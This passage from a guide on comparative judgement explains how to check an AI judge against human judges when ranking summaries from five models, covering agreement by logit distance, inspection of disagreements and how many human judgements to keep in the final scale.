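When two outputs are 1 logit apart, an AI judge that agrees with people 60% of the time is doing as well as another person would. People agree with each other much more often when the outputs are 3 logits apart, so 60% agreement there would mean that the AI is judging by different criteria. With 100 pairs, the evaluator will have few at each distance and should group them into broad ranges of distance.

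**3. Inspecting the largest disagreements.** Someone who doesn't know which choice was the AI's should check the summaries in these pairs against the reports. A few misclicks by tired judges are no reason to worry. If the AI repeatedly chooses the longer summary, or the one by a particular model, the evaluator should change the AI judge or its prompt and test again.

**4. Keeping human judgements in the final scale.** No More Marking's 10% human share amounts to more than 100,000 decisions in a large assessment, but would be only 40 for the forty summaries. Each of the five models would then appear in 16 human comparisons, and its position on a human-only scale would have a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so a substantial bias towards one model could go unnoticed. With the 200 human judgements from the first step, the standard error falls to about 0.2.

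The evaluator can add 200 AI judgements on other pairs to complete the scale. Adding thousands more would cost little, but the human choices would then have almost no influence on the scores. It is also worth fitting the human and AI choices separately and reporting any model whose position differs clearly between the two scales.
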